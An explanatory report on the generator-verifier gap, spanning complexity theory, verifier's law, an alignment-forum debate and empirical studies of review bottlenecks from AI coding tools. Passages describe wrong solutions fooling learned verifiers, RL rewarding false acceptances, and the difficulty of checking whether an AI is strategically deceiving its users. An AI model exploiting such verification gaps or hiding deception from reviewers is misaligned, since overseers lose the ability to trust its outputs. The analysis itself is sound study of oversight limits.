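# The generator-verifier gap: how the cost of checking AI outputs limits deployment and shapes system design

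## What is the generator-verifier gap?

The generator-verifier gap is the difference between producing an answer and checking one. A generator produces candidate answers. In current AI, this is usually a language model. A verifier judges those answers, and it can be a person, ordinary software, or another model. Producing and checking can differ in difficulty, cost and time, and people use the phrase for all of these differences, often without saying which they mean.

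Sudoku is the usual example. The solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A hard puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute or two. The checker reads 27 groups of nine cells and confirms that the printed clues are still in place, which requires no skill at solving. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses sudoku as a prime example of what AI researchers call asymmetry of verification, meaning that checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. The asymmetry can also be reversed, as with an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write.

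### The basic vocabulary

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one small piece at a time and chooses each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers use this variation by running the model many times on one problem and keeping all the answers, which is called sampling. A verifier can then choose among them, whereas it could only accept or reject a single answer.

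Whether the verifier picked well depends on the ground truth, which is the correct answer. For a school arithmetic problem, the ground truth is in an answer key. For most practical work, nobody has it in advance, so the verifier has to use a substitute. Programmers mostly use a test suite, a collection of small programs that run new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Wei points out that answer keys and test suites both take work to prepare, but that work is done once, and each check afterwards is quick.

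Substitute checks can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a wrong output, which then goes out marked as correct. For example, code may pass every test and still crash on an input the tests didn't include. A false rejection wastes a correct output, as when a marking program rejects 1/2 because the answer key lists 0.5. A careful sudoku check makes neither error, so sudoku makes checking look slightly more reliable than it usually is.

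Verifiers are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier such as an answer key or a test suite can provide the reward. A false acceptance then does more harm than a single bad answer, because training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

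### Difficulty, speed and a measured quantity

AI researchers often use the phrase to describe a gap in difficulty, where recognising a good answer to a task is easier than coming up with one. Noam Brown of OpenAI used it this way in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. The interviewer, Francois Chaubard, had objected that a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, would never arrive at merge sort, a much faster one, by thinking. Brown granted that such a model probably would not get beyond what it had seen. But if the chance of producing merge sort is above zero, Brown argued, enough attempts will produce it, and it will be easy to recognise because it sorts the list far sooner. Easy checking therefore helps only if the generator sometimes gets the answer right. Brown agreed that blind search takes a very long time and that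 a model needs prior knowledge to steer it towards promising candidates.

The difference in speed between generating and checking is separate from the difference in difficulty. Difficulty compares two tasks that the same person could do, while the speed difference that worries employers is between a machine that writes and a person who reads. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, roughly estimates that a competent developer writes a few hundred lines of carefully considered code in a day, while a large language model generates as much in seconds. Similarly, an AI system can draft fifty research papers, but a careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate each one.

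Suppose a model proposes 20 changes to a program every hour, and one reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each. The reviewer clears 4 an hour, so the queue grows by 16 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 128 changes are waiting, which is four more days of review. If the model were twice as fast, the reviewer would still clear 4 an hour, and the queue would grow by 36 an hour. When every change must pass the reviewer, the number cleared per hour is the rate of proposing or the rate of checking, whichever is lower. Once checking is slower, a faster generator doesn't increase that number, but cutting the review to seven and a half minutes would double it. The review bottleneck is the state in which outputs arrive faster than people can check them.

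The queue in the example grows even if checking is much easier than writing. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes checking a change might have needed a whole day to write it. The queue stops growing if people stop reading the changes. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray describes companies whose staff review AI-written code line by line and cannot keep up, and adds that the code often ships anyway.

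*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, 2026), which Murray's article reports on, models the mismatch in terms of money. Each task i has two costs: c_A(i), the cost of having an AI system carry it out, and c_H(i), the cost of having a human expert verify the result. Automation pays when c_A(i) is below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work. Verification is affordable when c_H(i) is below B, the most that anyone would pay to have the result checked. If c_A(i) is below w but c_H(i) is above B, automating the task saves money, but checking the result costs more than anyone would pay. The model treats verification as measurement after the fact, and a check counts only if it gives a result within an acceptable time.

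The phrase also refers to a specific measurement. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a "generation-verification gap" as, in essence, the rise in a generator's average score when a given verifier filters its outputs. In another invented case, a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. The verifier keeps 50 of the answers, and 30 of those are right. Filtering raises accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent, so the gap is 20 percentage points, even though the verifier accepted 20 wrong answers and rejected 10 right ones.

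A measured gap applies to a particular generator, verifier and set of problems. It can be zero even when checking is easy. If all of a model's sudoku grids are wrong, for example, no filter can raise its score. A large gap suggests that filtering a model's answers could improve its results, but it doesn't show how long a person would take to check them.

### From Gödel's letter to trained verifiers

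The question of difficulty is by far the oldest of these. On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about machines that search for proofs. *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reprints the letter in English. The letter begins with a machine that takes a logical formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. Gödel calls such a machine easy to construct. It could go through every string of n symbols and check mechanically whether any of them is a proof. But an alphabet of s symbols gives N = s^n strings, and with 20 symbols and a proof only 50 symbols long, N is above 10^65.

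Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow with the proof length n for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², the machine would need roughly log N or (log N)² steps where trial and error needs N. A machine could then take over a mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. Gödel thought such slow growth was "completely within the realm of possibility".

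The letter came to light only in the late 1980s. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (2010), says it can be seen as containing the first formulation of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. By the time the letter surfaced, computer scientists had long been working from a different starting point. Cook, in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), studied an imaginary computer, the nondeterministic Turing machine, which has a choice of moves at each step and accepts its input if any sequence of choices succeeds.

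One passage in Cook comes close to distinguishing finding from checking, though he doesn't use those terms. The problems that a nondeterministic Turing machine can settle in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the input's length) are those of the form "there is a short y such that R(x, y) holds", where an ordinary computer can test R in polynomial time. In a sudoku, x is the printed puzzle, y is the completed grid and R is the check. Cook proved that all problems of this form reduce to recognising tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whatever the truth values of their parts. A fast method for recognising tautologies would therefore give fast methods for all the others, and Cook took this as strong evidence that tautologies are hard to recognise.

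Meanwhile, early AI programmers used this split in a method called generate-and-test, in which one part of a program proposes candidates and another rejects those that fail. A well-documented case is DENDRAL, a project begun in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules apart and sorts the fragments by mass. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe how a planning program ruled out whole families of arrangements of a given set of atoms before a generator listed the remaining possible arrangements, each exactly once. A testing program called PREDICTOR then predicted how each candidate would break up in the instrument, so that the predicted spectrum could be compared with the laboratory spectrum.

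The planner could not do everything, because the chemical theory generally could not rule out a structure until it was complete. Chemists still had to examine the results. In a sample session with DENDRAL's constrained generator, 47 structures for a compound with the formula C12H14O survived all the constraints. When a list was too long to examine, chemists limited their reading time by adding constraints until the generator produced a manageable number of structures.

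DENDRAL's tester relied on rules that experts had written, whereas the verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) learned from examples. The OpenAI team was working on school mathematics, where language models of the time did badly because one mistake spoils every step after it. Just making the models bigger looked impractical, because a rough extrapolation suggested that solving 80 per cent of the test problems would take a model with 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), some 57,000 times as many as the largest model in the study.

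Cobbe and colleagues used one model to generate solutions and another to verify them. They trained the generator briefly on about 7,500 problems with written solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier on these labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, this improved results by about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. With small training sets, it brought no benefit. The team thought this was probably because the verifier overfitted to the correct answers before it learned to recognise correct reasoning.

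The method labeled training solutions by their final answer, so the verifier learned from some solutions that reached the correct number by faulty reasoning but were marked correct. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning. In tests with the smaller of their two main models, performance rose as the number of sampled solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that happen to fool the verifier, which a wide enough search eventually finds.

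Human reading speed hardly matters here. The trained verifier scored 100 solutions to each test problem, which would take a person an hour and forty minutes per problem at one minute per solution. Human checking became a concern once models could easily generate code and documents that no automatic check fully covers. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, who had earlier worked on driver assistance at Tesla, described the usual division of labour as one in which AI generates and people verify. He said that a 1,000-line change arrives instantly but is not much use, because somebody still has to make sure that it does the right thing, introduces no bugs and opens no security holes. He usually asked for small changes, one concrete thing at a time.

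## When is checking easier than producing, and when is it harder?

The most exact account of easy checking comes from complexity theory, the study of how much work a computer needs to solve a problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates, meaning evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Cook described these problems in 1971, with y as the certificate and R as the check.

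Suppose a university asks whether 60 exams fit into three sessions without a clash for any student. There are 3^60 ways to assign the exams, or about 4 × 10^28, which is too many to try. But a timetable that works proves the answer is yes, and a clerk can check it by looking for clashes student by student. Sometimes a no is also easy to prove, for example when one student takes four exams. In general, though, nobody knows of a short proof the clerk could check that every possible timetable fails, and the definition of NP doesn't require one.

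P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP, meaning that at least one problem in NP can't be solved in polynomial time. If they are right, exam timetabling can't be either, because every problem in NP reduces to it.

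The conjecture has few implications for everyday work. It concerns the worst case, so even if it is true, a program might still timetable every real university's exams in seconds. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Nobody has shown that factoring must be hard if P differs from NP. The conjecture also has no bearing on tasks outside NP, such as writing a good essay, where nobody can write down the check R. It can't settle whether language models judge answers better than they produce them, which takes experiments.

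### A check that costs less than the calculation

Checking can also take less computation than producing for problems that computers solve easily. Freivalds' algorithm, for example, checks the product of two matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications.

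Suppose someone claims that a table C equals AB. The checker flips a coin n times to make a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is right, the two lists agree. Each of these three products takes n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million.

A two-by-two example shows how the check catches errors. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A and B and (22, 51) from C, which exposes the error. Using r = (1, 1) also exposes it. The other two possible lists, (1, 0) and (0, 0), multiply the wrong entry by zero, so C passes.

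The chance that one round exposes a wrong product is at least one half for tables of any size. If C is wrong, then AB − C has some nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. Once all the coin flips except the j-th are settled, the i-th number in (AB − C)r is some constant c if the j-th flip gives 0, and c + d if it gives 1. These cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. A wrong product therefore survives 20 independent rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 2^20, which is less than one in a million. The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6 per cent of the number the schoolbook method needs. With exact arithmetic, the check never rejects a correct product. Faster ways of multiplying large matrices narrow the gap, but no known method gets down to n².

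The checker has to flip the coins after C arrives. A dishonest supplier who knew that r would be (1, 0) in every round could deliver the wrong table above and pass every time.

Many calculations can be checked with much less work, but these checks usually show less. The blog post *Automation and Validation* describes consistency checks, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. A correct result always passes such a check, but a wrong one can too, for instance when two errors in the accounts cancel out.

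### Wei's tasks and "verifier's law"

Few everyday tasks have a theorem that establishes how hard they are to check, so Wei sorts tasks by example. Besides sudoku, tasks that are much easier to check than to do include building a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years, although a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Answering a question from the BrowseComp set may require searching hundreds of websites, but confirming the answer takes far less time. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. The same is true of some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code takes as long as writing one's own. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

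In the Instagram example, the difficulty of checking depends on what "works" means. A layperson can see that photos load and messages arrive, but not whether a skilled attacker could steal users' passwords, which is much harder to check.

Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a test suite, can move a task from one group to another. If writing the tests for a programming task takes five hours and reading one program takes 20 minutes, the tests save time once there are more than 15 programs to check, provided they catch as much as a reader would. Some preparation helps only a little. Wei notes that for the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of the famous ones would still leave many answers to look up. And nobody can write an answer key for a problem that hasn't been solved.

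Wei concludes from these examples that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls this verifier's law. A task is easy to verify in this sense if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's explanation is that a model learns by many small adjustments, and a task with these properties allows many adjustments with a lot of information in each.

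Wei's main illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side length 1. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately without an answer key, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

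If developers trained AI hard on a task with all five properties and made no progress, that would be evidence against the law. Such a failure would be hard to establish, because the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. A failure to factor the product of two 1000-digit primes would not count, since a near miss earns no partial credit and the task therefore lacks the fifth property. A defender could also say that the task is not possible. If a task counts as possible only once someone has solved it, no failure can count against the law. A fair test would require naming the tasks in advance and choosing ones that people or older programs can already do.

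Success on tasks that are hard to check would also count against the law. Language models write fluent essays, although judging an essay is slow and readers disagree. A defender can answer that the models learned to write by predicting text, where every guess has a right answer. But then only the training signal has to be verifiable, not the task itself, and the law becomes much less useful for predicting which tasks AI will master.

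Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also remarks that benchmarks lacking the first four properties "would struggle to become popular", which undercuts this evidence. Suppose AI had solved 90 of 100 easily checked benchmarks. To learn whether easy checking made the difference, we would need the success rate on hard-to-check tasks of similar difficulty, and researchers have built few popular benchmarks from those. The mechanism is still plausible, and it supports a weaker claim, that easy and accurate checks help training when other things are equal. Wei calls the relationship "proportional", but that would require a unit of verifiability, which the essay doesn't define.

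How easy a task is to verify may also change as models improve. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own), argues that producing complex candidate solutions is no longer the difficult part and that reliably verifying them has become harder. It also argues that any verifier people can build is only a proxy for what they actually want. Yet programming looks like a model case for the law, because tests are quick to run.

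### The dispute over Wentworth's post

AI alignment researchers disagree about how widely the intuition from NP applies. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extends it to sport and shopping. He argues that spectators can tell who is playing well much more easily than they can play well themselves, and that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one, though he acknowledges that there are exceptions.

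John Wentworth, another such researcher, thinks the intuition rests on a biased sample, because NP is by definition the class of problems with easy checks. Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that P versus NP therefore supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. The post's counterexample is the task of producing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. A single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

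A commenter under the post offered a cleaner example of something that is easier to produce than to check, the semiprime, which is a product of two primes. For instance, 100,160,063 is 10,007 times 10,009. Anyone who has two 1000-digit primes can make a semiprime by multiplying them, but someone who receives only the product would, as far as anyone knows, have to factor it to be sure that it is one. The factoring example uses the same numbers, but the task there is to find the factors, which is hard to do and easy to check. If the supplier of a semiprime must also hand over the two primes, the checker only needs to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime.

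This also explains how checking can be harder than producing. Another commenter, defending the usual reading of P versus NP, pointed out that someone checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can always solve the problem themselves. But a task such as "supply a semiprime" has countless acceptable outputs, so a checker who does it from scratch gets another semiprime and still doesn't know whether the submitted number is one.

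The post's main critic in the discussion argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The critic compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who asks for a halting program might receive one that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The customer can send it back without working out whether it halts, and ask for a program that obviously does.

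Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result, is compatible with this reply. It rules out a general procedure for deciding whether the function that an arbitrary program computes has a given property, except for trivial properties that all such functions have or none have. Much can still be checked. For example, the reference article *Rice's theorem* notes that anyone can find out whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* replies to a paper that used the theorem to argue that nobody could show a superintelligent AI to be safe. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. That program's behaviour is quite predictable, and engineers reason successfully about far more complicated programs every day.

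Sending work back amounts to demanding a certificate. The programmer can supply statements about what the program does at each point, and the checker then only has to confirm them. *Program analysis is harder than verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) shows that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone has already supplied. Restricting what people may submit also makes checking easier. Many websites don't let users post HTML, the code used to write web pages, because it is hard to be sure that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format in which harmful instructions are much easier to rule out.

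### One flaw or no flaws

The defence of Wentworth's post in the discussion was that checking gets hard when a verifier must be right about every possible input, especially when an adversary is looking for one that will fool it. On this view, borderline cases are a side issue, and people underrate the difficulty of checking because they mostly choose to delegate work that is easy to check.

Requiring correctness on every input makes a problem formally harder. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) studies programs that translate one kind of problem into another. Checking that a translation is right for all inputs of a given length adds a further "for all" to whatever the two problems already involve. In practice, a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. If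 the program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a failure. Freivalds' check does much better because a single wrong entry affects the result for at least half of all random lists, whereas a bug in a program can affect the result for only one input.

An adversary can pick that input on purpose. According to the defence, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critic replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work.

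The two sides agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is harder than writing secure software. The critic attributed this almost entirely to the attacker's position, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness while the defender has to cover everything. But confirming a weakness is usually easy once someone has correctly pointed it out, so AI systems could search for flaws and people could confirm what they find. The critic asked for a counterexample, a software vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

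The defender answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, and cited jury trials, where ordinary people seem unable to tell which lawyer has found the real hole in the other's argument. The critic was unconvinced, replying that one can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that with software, an attack on the running system settles the argument. The critic had also looked at contest entries that deliberately hid malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. This is better evidence than jury trials, where jurors may also misunderstand or ignore their instructions, as another commenter noted. But it comes from tricks that people wrote and then explained, so it is weak evidence about flaws that nobody has found.

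Another commenter asked how this would end. An AI system reports a flaw, the programmers fix it, and the system looks again. Each report is easy to confirm, but the programmers want to know that the code does exactly what they intended, and confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that. As with the exam timetable, the claim that a program fails on some input has a short certificate, namely the input, but the claim that it fails on no input has no obvious certificate unless someone can supply a formal proof.

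The value of a review that finds nothing depends on how many flaws the reviewer misses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs each contain a flaw and a reviewer finds 90 per cent of them. The reviewer passes the 800 sound programs and 20 flawed ones, so 2.4 per cent of the passed programs are flawed. If the authors hide their flaws well and the reviewer finds only 30 per cent, 940 programs pass and 140 of them are flawed, or about 15 per cent. The reported flaws may be equally easy to confirm in both cases. The critic's argument is therefore a good reason to use AI systems to find flaws, but it is no basis for deciding how much to trust them when they find none.

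Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* names ease of verification as the main difference between Wentworth's views and those of Paul Christiano, a researcher who has defended delegating safety work to AI. Wentworth argues that most goods in a typical house are bad in ways the buyer didn't notice but would have paid to avoid. One commenter replied that this doesn't show checking is harder than producing, because buyers may well overlook a refrigerator's faults, but noticing them is still far easier than building a better refrigerator. Others said the post misdescribed Christiano's views. Wentworth answered that even one hard-to-check property can be enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it. An example would be whether an AI system is strategically deceiving its users.

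Both sides can be right because they make different claims. Checking an output may take a hundredth of the work of producing it and still be too hard for the person who has to check it. Among kinds of safety research, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about those that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods.

Commenters also discussed how a shopper could check that a refrigerator is the best one for their own long-term values. One counted this among the many real-world problems outside NP, while another objected that it isn't a problem in the mathematical sense. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is probably outside NP too, but a programmer can describe a method that would work given enough time. Faster computers would not help with the refrigerator, because nobody can write down exactly what the shopper values, and so nobody can describe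 a method for checking the choice.

Even when people write down a standard, it may be the wrong one. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software with a formal guarantee of correctness that held only if the two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The post notes that aircraft flying this way wouldn't need the software.

The table sets out how the two costs compare for the main types of task.

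| Task | Cost to produce | Cost to check | What makes the check cheap or dear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash-free exam timetable | Can be very high | Low | The finished timetable is its own certificate |
| The prime factors of a 2000-digit number | Practically out of reach | A split second | Multiplying the factors gives the number back |
| A product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices | A billion multiplications by the schoolbook method | About 60 million for 20 rounds | A random list exposes any error at least half the time |
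| The sum of two 900-digit numbers | Low | About the same | The checker repeats the addition |
| A competition mathematics answer | High | Seconds with an answer key | Someone has already solved the problem |
| A large semiprime without its factors | Low | Practically out of reach | The factors would settle it, but the checker doesn't have them |
| A large semiprime with its factors | Low | Low | The supplier provides the certificate |
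| A report of a security flaw | Often high | Usually low | The checker can try the attack |
| A program with no security flaws | High | Often higher | The check must cover every input, including those an attacker would choose |
| A factual essay | Fairly low | Often higher | Each statement needs its own check |
| A new diet | Seconds | Years | Only observing people over time can settle it |
| The best refrigerator for a particular person | Moderate | Unclear | Nobody can state the standard exactly |

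## Does human checking limit the use of AI in practice?

The best evidence comes from software development, because programmers' tools record every stage between writing code and publishing it. Developers save their work in small bundles called commits. When the work is ready, they open a pull request so that colleagues can inspect the changes and merge them into the project's main version. They periodically publish a new version, called a release. If people can't check AI-written code fast enough, commits should rise much more than releases. But the same pattern would appear if teams were slow to decide what to build, so it alone doesn't show that checking is the cause.

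### Many more commits, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run programs while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task independently and submit the result as a pull request.

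Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and people often try new tools when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They also applied the method to two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise among GitHub Pro subscribers and rose by 23 per cent among people who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Interactive agents raised commits by 109 per cent, so busy periods could explain only a small part of the increase.

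The table gives the average rise in each weekly measure 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, the figures are the agents' own output as a share of what the developer produced before adoption.

| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
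| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported |

Adding these effects together, Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rise by about 40 per cent with autocomplete alone, 140 per cent with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180 per cent with autonomous agents as well. The number of projects rises by about 50 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent. The figure for releases covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so it should be compared with the 140 per cent rise in commits.

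The release figure is also less certain than the others. The team had to leave out developers who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users. Releases rose by 29 per cent among those users and hardly at all among users of the interactive agents from GitHub and OpenAI, though the margins of error are wide.

All these figures are averages of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. Since the most active developers make most of the commits, the total number of commits rose by a much smaller percentage than the average.

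### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues summarise how gains shrink from stage to stage with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and very high for two brands of petrol. At 0.25, code and human effort are much more like shoes than petrol. If human effort became 10 per cent more expensive relative to code, a developer minimising costs would use only about 2.5 per cent more code for each hour of effort.

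In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. Suppose the previous stage's output grows by a factor G while human effort stays the same. This stage's output then grows by a factor of

(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The 0.75 means that a 1 per cent rise in the previous stage's output raises this stage's output by about 0.75 per cent. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent, so G is 3.28 and the formula gives 1.54, or 54 per cent more files, compared with a measured rise of 51 per cent. Applying the formula four more times gives rises of 30 per cent for commits (36 measured), 19 per cent for pull requests (11 measured), 13 per cent for projects (14 measured) and 9 per cent for releases (10 measured).

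Even if the amount of code grew without limit, the first factor would reach only the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, and releases would rise by less than 10 per cent. According to the model, making autocomplete even better at producing lines of code would barely increase releases.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it only to the autocomplete results. It underpredicts the effect of interactive agents, probably because these agents also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. Human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, so the 0.25 figure doesn't measure how hard it is to replace checking alone. The model also assumes that AI output which needs review is worth nothing until someone has reviewed it, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

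### Review queues inside firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured review directly. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and include code changes, task lists and calendars. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because legal and security approval took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compared changes in output at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. The comparison assumes that output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. If firms tended to adopt agents just before a planned expansion, the estimates would be too high.

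Chen and Stratton mainly measure finished work by the number of resolved issues. An issue is an entry in a firm's task list, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. This is a better measure than releases, because a project that publishes once a month will publish 12 releases a year even if each contains twice as many changes. Issues could have become larger after adoption, which would hide a rise in output, so Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

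The November 2026 version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), an essay by a software developer, reports its results. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44 per cent and pull requests by 35.7 per cent, but resolved issues rose by only 13.7 per cent, an increase Chen and Stratton call borderline. The time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56.1 per cent. Changes waited 59.9 per cent longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5 per cent longer.

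The August version covered 718 firms up to March 2026, and its estimates were lower. Pull requests rose by 23 per cent, but resolved issues didn't rise significantly. The data ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12 per cent, which is below the November estimate of 13.7 per cent. Newer agents may explain the difference, since the later data run to August 2026, but the set of firms also changed. It would be unwise to treat either figure as a stable estimate of how much of the rise in pull requests carries over to resolved issues.

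A longer wait for review doesn't by itself reduce output. If every change waits three days instead of two, the same number still comes out each week after the initial delay. Output falls when reviewers give up coding time to clear the queue, or when developers have to redo rejected work. Chen and Stratton found signs of both. They estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Pull requests also rose by 35.7 per cent and each took 56.1 per cent longer, so about twice as many would be open at any moment, provided firms approve the same share as before.

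Chen and Stratton also simulated software output to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 per cent and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4 per cent, ending 2.8 times as high as in the first case. The simulation shows how much output could gain from faster review if nothing else limited it. Over five years, something else probably would. For example, a firm that could build four times as much software would need to find four times as many things worth building.

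### How much of the lost gain is due to checking?

In Demirer and colleagues' figures, the increase in output shrinks between writing code and releasing it, mostly before another developer reviews the code. Interactive agents multiplied lines of code by 8.4 but pull requests by only 1.65. Some of this gap arises because developers read and approve an agent's edits as they go, and some may not be a loss at all, because agents tend to write wordier code than people do. Commits are therefore a safer starting point. They grew by a factor of 2.09, compared with 1.65 for pull requests and 1.20 for releases, so somewhat more than half of the fall from commits to releases comes after the pull request is opened. That part includes testing, integration and the decision when to publish, as well as review.

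Jellyfish discussed an early version of Chen and Stratton's study on its website, and listed code review as one of several possible reasons why firms weren't shipping more. The others included gathering requirements, making design decisions, testing, deployment and coordination between teams. Developers might also be spending the time they saved on cleaning up old code, and cautious firms might be giving AI mainly low-risk maintenance work. Jellyfish didn't estimate how much each reason mattered. The later finding that review times rose by more than half makes review a stronger candidate than the others, but doesn't rule them out.

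Some teams have trouble finishing and specifying work, apart from the problem of checking it. Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, describes a team whose agents produce about 50 pull requests a day. Work kept stalling at about 80 per cent done, and large features were too big for the agents to move forward. Cate cleared the stalled work and began writing a specification for each large feature, which a person reviews before the agents start. In mid-November, Cate expected that month's output to be about double that of September or October. The change also moved some of the checking earlier, when a person reads a plan instead of thousands of lines of code.

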